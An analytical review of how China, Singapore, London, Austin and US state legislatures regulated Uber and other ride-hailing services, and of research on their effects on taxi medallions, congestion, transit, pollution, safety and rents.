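The national government was divided. In 2015 the transport ministry published draft rules so restrictive that commentators compared them to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which held motor vehicles to about the pace of a horse. The state planning commission, which wanted a competitive digital economy, also objected. The final rules of July 2016 legalised ride-hailing nationwide but kept the principle that it should offer "high-quality" and "differentiated" service. A vice-minister explained this as a way to keep the newcomers in the expensive part of the market. The rules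 let each city decide what the principle meant in practice, and Xiong and Qiao suspect this was because the ministry did not want to be blamed for the outcome either way.

### Why Chinese cities wrote different rules

Cities used this freedom mostly to keep cheap cars out. Of 252 cities whose rules Xiong and Qiao had collected by early 2020, all but two set a minimum standard for the car, and about half of those expressed it as a price. They commonly required the car to cost at least 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as a local taxi, and a few, such as Changchun, required twice as much. Beijing and Shanghai accepted only drivers with a local *hukou*, a household registration that is very hard for migrant workers there to get. Many cities also deterred people who wanted to drive only a few evenings a week by making owners register their cars as commercial vehicles, which China requires to be scrapped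 after eight years.

Some cities paid the taxi trade to accept the change, usually where the city had something to gain. Taiyuan wanted investment from Didi and from BYD, the electric-car manufacturer. In 2016 it ordered all 8,200 of its petrol taxis to be replaced with BYD cars. These were priced at 300,000 yuan, but subsidies of up to 220,000 yuan meant a taxi driver could get one for as little as 80,000 yuan and compete better with Didi. Shenzhen, where BYD has its headquarters, paid drivers about 1,000 yuan a month. It also gave taxi companies extra licences if they bought electric cars and charged their drivers less.

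Xiong and Qiao make a convincing case that fear of unrest shaped the rules in Qingdao and Shenzhen. It is less clear how far that fear explains the rules in the other cities. Much of the evidence is what officials said about their own motives, and they may prefer to talk about stability rather than their colleagues' ties to taxi companies. Xiong and Qiao also did not check whether the cities with the most strikes wrote the strictest rules. Chengdu had a major taxi strike in 2015 but then adopted some of the loosest rules in China.

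*Institutional Flexibility and Business-Government Ties in China*, a master's thesis (Song, 2022), compares Chengdu and Jinan. Both are large provincial capitals, about 70 percent urban, with similar mixes of industry. Their ride-hailing rules differed widely at first, and the city with the stricter rules later became the more lenient of the two.

| | Chengdu | Jinan |
|---|---|---|
| First rules | November 2016 | December 2017 |
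| Cars allowed | Engine of at least 1.6 litres, or 1.4 with a turbo | Under a year old; petrol cars worth at least 120,000 yuan |
| Revised rules | July 2021 | October 2020 |
| Cars allowed | New registrations must be electric or hydrogen | Under three years old; petrol cars worth at least 105,000 yuan |

A car costing 40,000 to 60,000 yuan could meet Chengdu's original vehicle standard, which may be why Xiong and Qiao did not count it as a standard. Chengdu had licensed 24 ride-hailing companies by late 2018, while Jinan had licensed eight by January 2019.

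Song attributes the early difference to taxi-licence revenue, which falls if ride-hailing makes the licences less valuable. Jinan was still auctioning licences when it wrote its first ride-hailing rules, and stopped two months later. Chengdu had stopped charging for them ten months before it wrote its own rules. The later reversal came from higher levels of government. Chinese officials' careers depend partly on meeting targets set by their superiors, and a 2021 clean-air plan required Chengdu to admit only green-energy cars to ride-hailing. Jinan also had pollution targets but did not apply them to ride-hailing. Didi worked with both cities on maps, buses and traffic lights, but Song found no sign that these projects softened either city's rules.

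The match is looser than Song suggests. Jinan had its own reason to keep extra cars off the road, because a mapping company rated it the most congested city in China in 2016 and, unlike Chengdu, it had no metro. Still, the reversal is useful evidence against one popular explanation, that Sichuan province, where Chengdu lies, is friendlier to business than Shandong, where Jinan lies. Such old local traditions don't reverse in four years. Chengdu's electric-car rule was also strict but not written to protect taxis, so ranking cities by strictness alone can mix up different motives.

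### Singapore watched first

Singapore let Uber start in early 2013 and made no special rules for it for well over a year. Passengers had trouble finding taxis at peak hours, and the government was promoting new technology under a programme called Smart Nation. *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing* (Li, Taeihagh and de Jong, 2018) covers what happened next, up to January 2018.

The government responded to taxi drivers' complaints in stages, starting with apps that booked ordinary taxis. Under a 2015 law, any such app with more than 20 taxis had to register, use only licensed taxi drivers, show its charges in advance and share live booking data. Apps could not make passengers give a destination before booking, which would have let drivers avoid unprofitable trips. Running an unregistered service carried a fine of up to $10,000, six months in jail or both.

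Rules for private cars came later. The government consulted taxi drivers, ride-hailing companies and passengers in late 2015, and in April 2016 it announced a new licence for private-hire drivers, which required a medical examination, a background check and a ten-hour course with tests. The requirement took effect in 2017, more than four years after Uber arrived. Uber and its regional rival Grab offered to pay their drivers' licensing costs, and by June over 90 percent of Uber's drivers had enrolled in a scheme to speed up their applications.

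Singapore also loosened its taxi rules, shortening drivers' training and dropping a requirement that a set share of cabs cover at least 250 kilometres a day. Five taxi companies joined Grab's app, and the largest, ComfortDelGro, agreed to buy a majority stake in Uber's car-rental business, subject to approval by the competition authority.

Few American cities tightened the rules for one side while loosening them for the other, as Singapore did. This was easier in Singapore because the national government also runs the city, so Uber could not turn to a friendlier state legislature. Waiting also had drawbacks. The share of taxis without a passenger rose from 4.2 percent in 2015 to 5.9 percent in the first eleven months of 2016, and in September 2016 a 19-year-old woman died in a crash involving an Uber car, before the driver-licensing rules took effect. Li and colleagues interviewed only seven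 people, so their account is a better guide to the order of events than to the arguments inside the government.

### London's conditional licences

In London, Uber's drivers already had private-hire licences. The dispute was about the company itself, which needed an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. TfL may license only operators it considers "fit and proper".

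In September 2017 Transport for London (TfL) decided that Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold a private hire licence. Its reasons included how Uber checked drivers' backgrounds and reported serious crimes, according to Engadget's *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license* (2022). Uber turned to its users, as it had in America, and a petition reportedly gathered 500,000 signatures within hours. In *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017), the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, replied that TfL had made the decision independently. Uber appealed, which allowed it to keep operating.

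In June 2018 a magistrate gave Uber a 15-month licence, shorter than usual, with conditions. TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* lists some of them: an independently verified report every six months, three non-executive directors on the board, and 28 days' notice of changes to how the company operated.

These conditions only partly changed Uber's conduct. When TfL refused a licence again in November 2019, it acknowledged that Uber had become more open and had improved its leadership and systems. But TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) reports that unauthorised drivers had been able to put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 uninsured trips. Uber appealed again and fixed the gaps. In September 2020 a judge found it fit and proper "despite their historical failings", according to Local Government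 Lawyer's *Uber wins appeal over refusal of London PHV licence*.

Gouriet and Holland point out in *Uber and the fit and proper person test* that Uber committed many breaches during what was supposed to be a probationary licence. If a company can break its conditions, repair the damage before the appeal and carry on, the threat of losing its licence becomes somewhat weaker. Yet TfL got changes that fines on individual drivers had rarely produced elsewhere, and it did so while riders kept the service. Uber has since received two 30-month licences. The current one runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024).

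### Which American explanations carry over

Uber reached bigger economies sooner, so market size explains its timing abroad much as it does in the United States. Limits on taxi licences also help explain who objected. In Sweden, where anyone qualified could run a cab, at least one large taxi company welcomed Uber. But Germany and the United States had similar limits and opposite results, so the limits don't explain who won.

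The link between long-serving mayors and bans can't apply directly where a court, a ministry or an appointed agency decides, but the broader pattern still holds that officials respond to whoever can threaten their careers. In an American city with a close election, that was often Uber's riders. In Qingdao it was the taxi drivers, so officials restricted ride-hailing. Drivers in Wuhan were raising similar alarms in 2024 about Baidu's driverless taxis.

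Rider campaigns worked poorly outside the United States. They need politicians who can change the decision and a service that has run long enough to have devoted users. In London the service had such users, but the decision was made by an agency that had to apply a legal test. In Germany UberPop had little time to attract devoted users.

Launching without permission worked in the United States largely because fines were small and each city had to fight the companies alone. Abroad, a nationwide injunction and heavy fines on drivers removed both advantages. This suggests that the American result owed more to weak enforcement in many separate places than to the app's popularity.

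## Whether the cities' objections proved right

Officials who resisted ride-hailing expected it to ruin taxi owners, clog the streets, draw passengers off buses and put people in cars with unsafe drivers. The companies promised nearly the opposite, including less traffic and fewer private cars. Taxi owners were right about their own losses. Traffic got worse in dense cities at busy hours, but not everywhere. Public transport lost riders in some places and gained them in others, and the evidence on safety is split.

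### Comparing cities before and after Uber

Most of this research uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a city had 600 cars per 1,000 residents before Uber arrived and 620 two years later. Over the same two years, similar cities without Uber went from 500 to 512. The first city gained 20 cars and the others gained 12, so the estimated effect of Uber is 8 cars per 1,000 residents:

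effect = (change in cities that got Uber) − (change in cities that did not)

The comparison uses only the changes, so it doesn't matter that the first city had more cars from the start. It does assume that the first city would also have gained 12 cars without Uber. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Uber, so researchers usually check whether the two groups of cities followed similar trends in the years before it arrived. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often fail to detect real differences in trends.

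The assumption is harder to defend because Uber went first to large, dense cities with high wages. If jobs and traffic were already growing faster in those cities, the estimated effect of Uber would include congestion that would have happened anyway. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing only similar cities. They can also study what happened when ride-hailing companies left a city, as Uber and Lyft left Austin in May 2016 over fingerprint checks.

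Studies can also go wrong by comparing cities Uber has just entered with cities that already had it. Suppose Uber reduces bus ridership by 1 percent in its first year in a city and by another 2 percent in its second. If a city in its first year is compared with a city in its second, Uber appears to have raised ridership in the first city by 1 percent, even though it reduced ridership in both. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing a city only with places that Uber has not yet entered.

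### Taxi owners and their debts

New York medallion prices show how much owners lost.

| Date | Price of a New York medallion |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | $863,742 |
| January 2018 | $188,796 |
| November 2019 | $164,518 |
| May 2021 | $79,106 |
| May 2022 | $137,330 |
| October 2025 | about $115,000 |

The figures up to 2019 are averages from the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020). Those for 2021 and 2022 come from *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*, in the trade magazine Chauffeur Driven, and the latest from AutoMarketplace's *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025). Foreclosures accounted for two-thirds of the transfers in 2019, which probably lowered that year's average. But even the median sale price that November, $200,000, was less than a quarter of the 2014 price.

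Ride-hailing took much of the taxis' business. The Task Force counted about 485,000 taxi trips a day in 2014 and 296,000 in early 2018, a fall of 39 percent, while app trips reached 600,000 a day. A medallion's value depends on the income left after paying for the driver, the car and the fuel, so losing 39 percent of trips can reduce that value by far more than 39 percent.

Reckless lending also played a large part. According to New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024), some lenders pushed medallion prices up by financing purchases above the market rate, and industry veterans thought the bubble would have burst even without Uber. Many owners had borrowed against their medallions to buy homes or pay for college, often with loans that required one very large payment after three or five years. Mohammed Hoque, a driver from Queens who earned about $30,000 a year, bought a medallion in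 2014 with a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million, more than he could plausibly have afforded however many passengers he drove.

Lending in New York can't be the whole explanation, because medallion markets collapsed in other cities too. Anil and Ellison charted prices in cities including Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia. Prices levelled off soon after Uber arrived and then fell steeply, and the number of sales often dropped before prices did. Most likely, ride-hailing cut what a medallion could earn, while the lending explains why prices had climbed so high and why the fall bankrupted so many people. By 2020 more than 950 New York owners had filed for bankruptcy. The city had also profited from the boom, raising about $359 million from its last three medallion auctions, in 2013 and 2014.

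New York eventually paid for some of the damage. In 2021 the largest lender agreed to cut each owner's debt to $170,000, from an average of $550,000, and to cap payments at $1,122 a month, according to the Sunnyside Post, a Queens news site. The city contributed $30,000 per driver and guaranteed the loans. By September 2022 more than 1,000 owners had received over $225 million in debt relief, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2022). Hundreds of others were still in debt two years later because their lenders wouldn't accept the terms.

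People who drove taxis without owning a medallion lost much less. Berger and colleagues compared American cities and found that Uber's arrival lowered taxi drivers' earnings by about 10 percent relative to other workers, with no clear change in how much they worked (summarised in Konishi and Ono, 2024, *Is Ride-sharing Good for Environment?*). A driver can switch to Uber when taxi work becomes scarce, but a medallion is useful only for running a taxi. The 10 percent is an average, so it is a poor guide to the losses of owner-drivers whose loan payments stayed the same as their fares fell.

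The damage to the taxi trade also varied from city to city. *Exploring Preferences for Transportation Modes in the City of Munich* (2022) cites research that found taxi trips fell 65 percent in San Francisco from 2012 to 2014, 18 percent in Toronto and 15 percent in Dubai.

In New York, Uber now sends some ride requests to yellow taxis through taxi-booking apps. In one recent month it sent them more than 800,000 requests in Manhattan, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). This gives medallion owners a new source of passengers, but it is not expected to bring medallion prices back to their 2014 level.

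### Traffic

The most detailed evidence that ride-hailing made traffic worse comes from San Francisco. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) combines the positions of Uber and Lyft cars with measured speeds on the city's main roads. The researchers collected the positions from the companies' own systems every few seconds for six weeks in 2016. The speeds are from 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, and from 2016. To estimate what would have happened without the services, the researchers used the city's traffic model, which predicts trips from population, jobs and the road network. Its designers had fitted it to 2010 conditions, so its predictions left out the effect of ride-hailing.

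In the model, delays grew by 22 percent without ride-hailing, as the city added jobs and residents, and by 62 percent with it. Every ten ride-hailing cars on a street replaced only about three other cars, so most of them were extra traffic. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers also held up traffic. On major roads, each stop disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds on average, although a passenger needs only about a minute to get in or out.

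In *Report Finds Transportation Network Companies Caused Approximately Half of SF's Increase*, San Francisco's county transport authority, whose staff helped write the study, attributed 51 percent of the increase in delay to ride-hailing. The study's own totals imply about 64 percent. The figures probably differ because of how the delay is divided among causes. An extra car causes more delay on a crowded road than on an empty one, so a cause appears to account for more of the delay if it is added last in the calculation.

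The study had no comparison city, so its result depends on the traffic model being right about 2016. Uber's representatives blamed deliveries and tourists instead. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that extra tourists could have added at most about 1 percent to trips within the city, but they had no data on deliveries. They point out that delays grew most on the streets and during the hours with the most ride-hailing. Any other explanation would have to fit that pattern, and restaurant deliveries might partly fit it.

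Outside the big cities, ride-hailing may have reduced congestion. Krishnamurthy and Ngo (2024), in *Do ride-hailing services worsen freeway congestion and air quality?*, used hourly readings from road sensors in 37 California counties between 2009 and 2015. UberX had entered 19 of them by the end of that period. In the average county it entered, weekday freeway delay fell by about 13 percent. Delay fell around midday and at night but rose by 25 percent in the evening rush, which they defined as 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. Overall delay also rose in the state's five most populous counties, where more than half of Californians live, so the average Californian probably didn't benefit.

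Krishnamurthy and Ngo checked that traffic in the two groups of counties had not diverged before Uber arrived. They also reassigned the entry dates at random 999 times, and the random dates rarely produced an effect as large as the real one. It is puzzling, though, that delay fell even though miles driven per person rose by 8 percent, and the rise in mileage disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Looking at freeways also favours Uber, since drivers wait for passengers and pick them up on ordinary streets.

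An earlier national comparison by Li, Hong and Zhang found that Uber reduced congestion. Erhardt and colleagues object that the study used one congestion figure per metropolitan area per year and recorded only whether Uber was present, so a city with fifty drivers counted the same as one with thousands.

New York's city government concluded in its own study that ride-hailing had not caused the recent rise in congestion, but it assumed that the apps would mostly replace yellow-taxi trips. Later trip counts don't support that assumption. Taxis lost about 189,000 trips a day between 2014 and early 2018, while the apps reached 600,000 a day, so fewer than a third of app trips could have come from yellow taxis unless taxi use would otherwise have grown. Some of the rest replaced car-service trips, but many must have been new or replaced trips by subway, bus or foot. Ride-hailing cars in New York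 also drove about half their miles without a passenger, compared with 20 percent in San Francisco. Robotaxis drive empty miles too. Bruce Schaller, the taxi consultant, estimated that ride-hailing had added 5.7 billion miles of driving in the nine largest American metropolitan areas, according to Human Transit's *Is Ride-Hailing to Blame for Rising Congestion?*

The estimate from Austin is smaller. The economist Matthew Tarduno compared traffic before and after Uber and Lyft suspended service there, and found that the two services had slowed daytime traffic by about 2.3 percent, with the effect concentrated around midday. He still put the cost to other road users at between $33 million and $52 million a year. His study covers one event in one medium-sized city, but the companies left because of a dispute over fingerprints, so traffic trends can't explain the timing.

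Cities were therefore right about traffic in crowded centres, where most of the objections came from, but they had remedies other than a ban. In January 2025 New York began charging vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Over the following months, the number of vehicles entering fell by 11 percent and speeds inside the zone rose by 4.6 percent, although the combined number of taxi and app trips there rose by 1.4 percent.

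### Car ownership, transit and air pollution

Lyft and Uber hoped that people who could always get a ride would give up their cars, but drivers need cars to work. *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2020) examines which effect was larger in 224 American urban areas that the services had entered by the end of 2017. The researchers gave more weight to comparison cities that resembled the ones entered. Vehicle registrations per person rose by an average of 0.7 percent (95 percent interval 0.1 to 1.3 percent), which would mean about 4,200 more vehicles in a city with 600,000.

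The effect on registrations varied widely around the average, from an estimated fall of 11.0 percent in Redding, California, to an estimated rise of 15.7 percent in Gainesville, Florida. Registrations rose detectably in 58 areas, fell in 38 and showed no clear change in the rest. Increases were larger in places where most people already drove and where the population was growing slowly. Ward and colleagues caution against trusting the estimate for any one city, since it rests on a single arrival of ride-hailing. The overall result is also fragile, because the average effect became negative when they grouped the same data by state instead of by urban area.

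Some riders relied on the services in place of a car. After the suspension in Austin, 41 percent of surveyed users went back to driving and 9 percent bought a vehicle, according to research cited in *Eliciting Preferences of Ridehailing Users and Drivers* (2019). This is consistent with a small overall increase in registrations, because the survey covered passengers, while registrations include cars people bought to drive for Uber. There is little support for either the promise of fewer cars or the fear of a great many more.

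Ward and colleagues found that the average effect on public transport was close to zero, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle much. It is compatible with anything from a 2.2 percent fall in trips to a 2.3 percent rise. *Ride-hailing Impacts on Transit Ridership* (2020), a Chicago case study, cites earlier research that found falls within that range, of 1.3 percent in urban rail ridership and 1.7 percent in bus ridership. It also cites a 3 percent rise in commuter rail ridership. A train passenger may need a car for the last mile from the station, while a bus passenger going two miles across town can take a car instead.

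Prices also mattered. Nelson and Sadowsky, whose work the Chicago study also reviews, found that transit ridership rose after the first ride-hailing company entered a region and fell after the second entered. They suggest that competition between the companies made rides cheap and quick enough to replace the bus. Ward and colleagues found that transit lost more passengers in areas with high incomes and many childless households, where people could more easily afford to switch.

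Konishi and Ono studied the same question using satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant that comes largely from exhausts, for 348 metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2018. Because Uber chose dense cities first, they compared cities of similar density to reduce bias. In the urban parts of the densest areas, nitrogen dioxide fell by roughly 3 to 10 percent after ride-hailing arrived, more people commuted by public transport, and fewer drove. Elsewhere they found no clear effect on pollution. In Austin, pollution and car commuting both fell when the ride-hailing services left.

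Konishi and Ono consider their results consistent with those from California, but the two studies disagree about nitrogen dioxide. In California, Krishnamurthy and Ngo found 8 percent more of it in the most populous counties. The results could both be correct, because populous counties aren't always dense and ground monitors measure the air in only a few places. So far, the evidence that ride-hailing cleans the air of big cities is mixed. Whether ride-hailing harms transit depends on the city, particularly on whether people there can combine a car ride with a train.

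### Crashes and crime

Ride-hailing could make roads safer by giving drunk people another way home, or more dangerous by putting more cars on the road. Deaths depend on both:

deaths = miles driven × deaths per mile

Ride-hailing could reduce drunk driving and still increase traffic deaths. If the services cut the risk of death per mile by 3 percent but added 5 percent to total mileage, deaths would rise by about 2 percent.

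The evidence on drunk driving is mostly favourable to ride-hailing. Greenwood and Wattal found fewer alcohol-related road deaths in California towns after UberX arrived, and Dills and Mulholland found fewer arrests for drunk driving across the United States. In Houston, convictions for impaired driving on Friday and Saturday nights fell by 28 percent, according to *Association of Rideshare Use With Alcohol-Associated Motor Vehicle Crash Trauma*. The same study links Uber to a 67 percent reduction in crash injuries, but that figure is per unit of ride volume, not a fall in the city's total injuries. The study also had no comparison cities, so it is unclear whether injuries were falling anyway. Convictions did not track the number of Uber rides, which makes it harder to credit Uber with the whole decline.

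Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing increased or reduced road deaths of all kinds. Dills and Mulholland found fewer fatal crashes. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) found more, among pedestrians as well as people in cars, and attribute the increase to extra traffic. Both groups compared places before and after Uber entered, so neither used a plainly inferior method. It is therefore still unclear whether the cities were right to predict more crashes or the companies were right to predict fewer.

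The newest work, Zago's *Ride-Sharing and Public Safety* (2026), followed all 645 municipalities in the Brazilian state of São Paulo from 2012 to 2021. It used one of the newer methods that keep early-entry cities out of the comparison group. After UberX arrived, traffic injuries fell by up to 28 percent, vehicle thefts by 24 percent, vehicle robberies by 27 percent and rapes by 20 percent. Traffic deaths classed as manslaughter fell by 15 percent, although that estimate was less certain, and those classed as homicide rose by 15.6 percent.

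It is hard to see why safer roads would raise one kind of traffic death and lower another. Most of the effects also took three to four years to appear, so they could be seen only in municipalities that Uber had entered by about 2018, and some of those later years fell during the pandemic. Zago did not test why crime fell. It may have fallen because people who take an Uber at night leave fewer cars parked on the street and spend less time walking alone.

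None of this research resolves the safety objection that councils debated most, that the companies' background checks let dangerous drivers through. A fall in rape across a municipality doesn't show how often drivers attacked passengers, or whether fingerprinting drivers would have prevented those attacks.

### House prices and renters

Uber may have raised rents, though this was not among the main objections when it arrived. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2024), in *Transportation Technology and Gentrification*, studied American metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2019, comparing places that ride-hailing services had entered with places they had not yet reached. In urban neighbourhoods, house prices rose by an average of 9 percent over the four years after entry, and rents rose by 6 percent. Suburbs showed little change.

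Agarwal and colleagues argue that easy car rides made cheaper neighbourhoods near the centre attractive to people with money. The number of high-income households in urban areas rose by an average of 3.5 percent, and the newcomers tended to be young and without children. Homeowners who already lived there were no more likely to move away, and they fell behind on their debts less often. Among existing residents who didn't own their homes, moves out of the area rose by 11 percent and late debt payments by 42 percent.

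The size of the effect is hard to believe. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that New York's Second Avenue Subway raised property prices by 8 percent, and a new subway line changes how people travel far more than an app that carried about 0.5 percent of American passenger trips. Young professionals were moving into city centres during these years for other reasons, including jobs and restaurants. If they moved fastest into the cities that Uber entered first, the study would count their arrival as an effect of Uber.

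To answer this objection, Agarwal and colleagues showed that population, not local economic trends, largely determined when the services arrived. They also compared urban neighbourhoods with suburbs of the same metropolitan area, which rules out causes that affected the whole area equally but not a general shift from suburbs to centres. Austin provides better evidence, because urban rents there fell by about 2 percent when Uber and Lyft left. This supports the claim that ride-hailing affects housing, but a short absence from one city can't confirm the much larger national figures.

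### What riders and drivers gained

Resistance to ride-hailing also kept a useful service from people who wanted it. Economists measure riders' gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay for their trips and what they did pay. The estimate for UberX, almost $7 billion a year, leaves out delays to everyone else. Tarduno's work on Austin suggests that this omission matters, because the cost of slower traffic there came close to the value riders got, according to BSI Economics' *Uberralenti?*.

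The companies' case is strongest outside city centres, where riders had the most to gain. In 2014, 90 percent of New York's yellow-taxi trips began in Manhattan. According to the Taxi and Limousine Commission, about 65 percent of Uber and Lyft trips in January 2026 began in the other four boroughs. The average wait was 5.4 minutes citywide and no more than 6.6 minutes in any borough. The commission has no comparable figure for the years before the apps, but yellow taxis had largely left the boroughs outside Manhattan to neighbourhood car services and illegal street pick-ups.

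Many drivers valued being able to choose their hours. Anil and Ellison cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that flexible hours more than doubled drivers' surplus, meaning their pay above the least they would have accepted for the work. The estimate comes from Uber's own data, which cover people who had already chosen to drive and probably value flexibility more than most workers do.

Ride-hailing may also have helped people who had lost other jobs. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of ride-sharing*, Tucker Omberg estimates that Uber's arrival lowered a city's unemployment rate by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between 2013 and 2018, or 2,000 to 5,000 people in a workforce of a million. Omberg found similar results with several methods. But unemployment was falling across the country in those years, so small differences in how quickly cities recovered could account for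 much of the effect. Any wage gain for low-paid workers was very small.

In New York, drivers for Uber and Lyft typically took in between $1,100 and $1,400 a week in the year to January 2026, before paying for the car, fuel and insurance. The city has set a minimum pay rate for their trips since 2019. It raised the rate again in 2025, after an independent study found that drivers' expenses had grown faster than inflation. The new rules also protected drivers from lockouts, in which the companies avoided the cost of the minimum by stopping drivers from logging in. Some drivers said the lockouts had cost them nearly half their income.

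## How state laws, withdrawals and caps settled the disputes

New York City could set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers because the state legislature had left the city in charge of regulating ride-hailing. Most other large American cities had lost that power by 2018, because the companies had gone to state legislatures and won terms that city councils, and in Austin also the voters, had refused them.

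### Austin's fingerprint rule

UberX and Lyft launched in Austin without permission in the first half of 2014. The council legalised them that autumn under temporary rules, then spent more than a year arguing about permanent ones. Uber aimed its campaign at Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's mobility committee. Its app showed riders a "Kitchen" option offering a horse and buggy, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a critical study from two groups that campaign for workers.

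In December 2015 the council passed its ordinance anyway. Drivers had to give their fingerprints to the city's transport department. State police and the FBI would check the prints against criminal records, and the department would then decide who could drive. The ordinance also required an emblem on each car, banned picking up passengers in a traffic lane and limited drivers to 12 hours in any 24.

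Supporters of the companies collected more than 25,000 valid signatures for a replacement ordinance that the companies had written. The city charter required the council to adopt it or put it to voters, and the council chose to put it to voters. The measure, Proposition 1, would have kept most of the council's rules, including the standards that disqualified a driver, but let the companies' contractors run the background checks using names, social security numbers and past addresses. JD Supra, a legal news site, suggests that the ballot wording hurt the proposition, because it asked voters whether to "repeal and prohibit required fingerprinting".

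Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million campaigning for Proposition 1 in Austin, with support from the Chamber of Commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Voters rejected it on 7 May 2016 by 48,673 to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune's *Austin's Proposition 1 Defeated* (2016). The companies had spent about $220 for each vote in favor. Two days after the vote, both stopped service in the city.

### Why the companies fought over fingerprints

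Both sides wanted background checks and agreed on who should fail them. The companies objected mainly to the delay. Results could take four to eight weeks where drivers had to visit a police station, while Uber's contractor needed two to four days.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. TravelPulse's *Uber, Lyft Launch Into Fingerprint Fray*, which summarises an Associated Press report, describes a wait of days rather than about 24 hours. In Houston, which had required fingerprints since 2014, Uber said in *Moving Houston Forward* that new drivers took an average of four months to get a licence. That figure covers about ten steps, including a drug test and a medical examination, so fingerprinting can explain only part of the wait. Uber counted about 20,000 people in Houston who had passed its screening but not finished the city's process.

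Losing applicants makes the service worse for riders. With half as many idle cars, the nearest one is about 40 percent farther away. A supporter of Proposition 1 told the San Antonio Report that waits and surge prices in Houston were already "going through the roof", but gave no figures.

The companies were probably also thinking about other cities. Houston and New York were the only two cities where Uber operated under a fingerprint rule, and accepting one in Austin would have made it harder to refuse elsewhere. David Butts, who led the campaign against Proposition 1, said Uber had wanted to make Austin an example to the nation, but Austin had made an example of Uber instead.

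The city had a reasonable safety argument, because fingerprints can identify an applicant using a false name whom a name-based check might miss. TheBlaze (2016) describes a Houston city report on applicants who had passed the companies' commercial checks but whose fingerprints turned up charges that included murder and sexual assault. One applicant had 24 aliases and an active arrest warrant. These cases show that the commercial checks missed people, but not how often, and the charges may not have led to convictions. JD Supra points out that the FBI's records also have gaps, so a fingerprint check can wrongly reject or clear an applicant.

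The rule also depended on drivers going through the licensing process. In 2015 Houston police arrested an Uber driver, who had been driving without a city licence, on a charge of sexually assaulting a passenger. The Texas Tribune (2015) quotes a city official who said that the licensing check would have rejected the man because he had recently been in federal prison and was still on probation.

### A year without Uber and Lyft

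Fortune (2016) reported Uber and Lyft's estimates that they had held 95 percent of Austin's ride-hailing market and that as many as 10,000 drivers lost work when they left. Other companies arrived quickly. Fasten, a start-up, began carrying passengers in early June. Get Me, a Texas company, had promised to stay whatever the result. Taxi drivers ran a cooperative, and a non-profit ride-hailing service opened. Borkholder and colleagues count twelve new ride-hailing companies in all, seven of which were still operating in spring 2017.

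Austin therefore had ride-hailing throughout, under the rules its voters had chosen, though the service was probably worse, at least at first. If seven companies of equal size split the drivers, the nearest car on any one app is about 2.6 times as far away as it would be if all the drivers used the same app. Drivers can reduce this problem by working for several companies at once. Even so, the survey described earlier found that many former Uber and Lyft riders went back to driving themselves.

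In Houston, Lyft left over the city's rules while Uber stayed. Uber threatened to leave in April 2016, but that November, with the city about to host the Super Bowl, it accepted a compromise that kept the fingerprint check and simplified other parts of the licensing process. Uber told Fortune that it still opposed fingerprinting and hoped a state law would settle the dispute. Its decision to stay in the country's fourth-largest city suggests that it could have operated in Austin too, though with slower recruitment.

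One or both companies also suspended service in Corpus Christi, Midland and Galveston. Uber had chosen to leave Galveston, but residents asked a council member why the city had not allowed the company to operate. Get Me was still carrying passengers there.

### The Texas law of 2017

The Texas legislature passed House Bill 100 in May 2017. It cancelled every local ride-hailing rule in the state, including those that 20 cities had approved since 2014, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin after just over a year away. Borkholder and colleagues compare the new law with the two cities' rules:

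| | Austin | Houston | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| City permit for drivers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on working hours | 12 in 24 | 12 in 24 | None |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on surge pricing | Yes | No | No |
| Company's fee | Varied | 2% of revenue | State fee, proposed at $10,500, then $7,500 a year |

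Airports and cruise terminals could still set some rules and charge fees. Under *Tex. Occ. Code § 2402.003* (2017), cities kept their ordinary traffic rules as long as these applied equally to all cars.

The mayor of Austin testified against the bill, as did officials or representatives from Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio. The companies had far more lobbyists, including 26 for Uber alone that year. Texas publishes lobbying costs only as ranges. The ranges in *Uber State Interference* add up to at most $5.2 million for the two companies combined over the 2015 session, 2016 and the first half of 2017. The companies therefore won the state for less than the $8.6 million they had spent on a losing campaign in one city.

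### How many states overruled their cities

By August 2017, 33 states had explicitly barred cities from regulating ride-hailing and seven more had barred them in part. Mobility Lab, a county transport programme in Virginia that favours local rules, reported these figures from the Texas A&M institute in *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018). Borkholder and colleagues put the number at 41 states in January 2018.

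The two counts nearly agree. The 41 includes states that took away only some local power, so the comparable figure is 33 plus seven, or 40. Borkholder and colleagues also counted laws that restrict cities implicitly, which probably accounts for the extra state.

By two later counts, 42 states overrode their cities. Racabi, in *State TNC and MC Legislation*, counted them from the 45 states whose laws went beyond insurance. Rosebrook (2019), in *Uber Politics*, a dissertation on how states took over the issue, counted 38 states that overrode cities explicitly and four that made a state utility commission the regulator.

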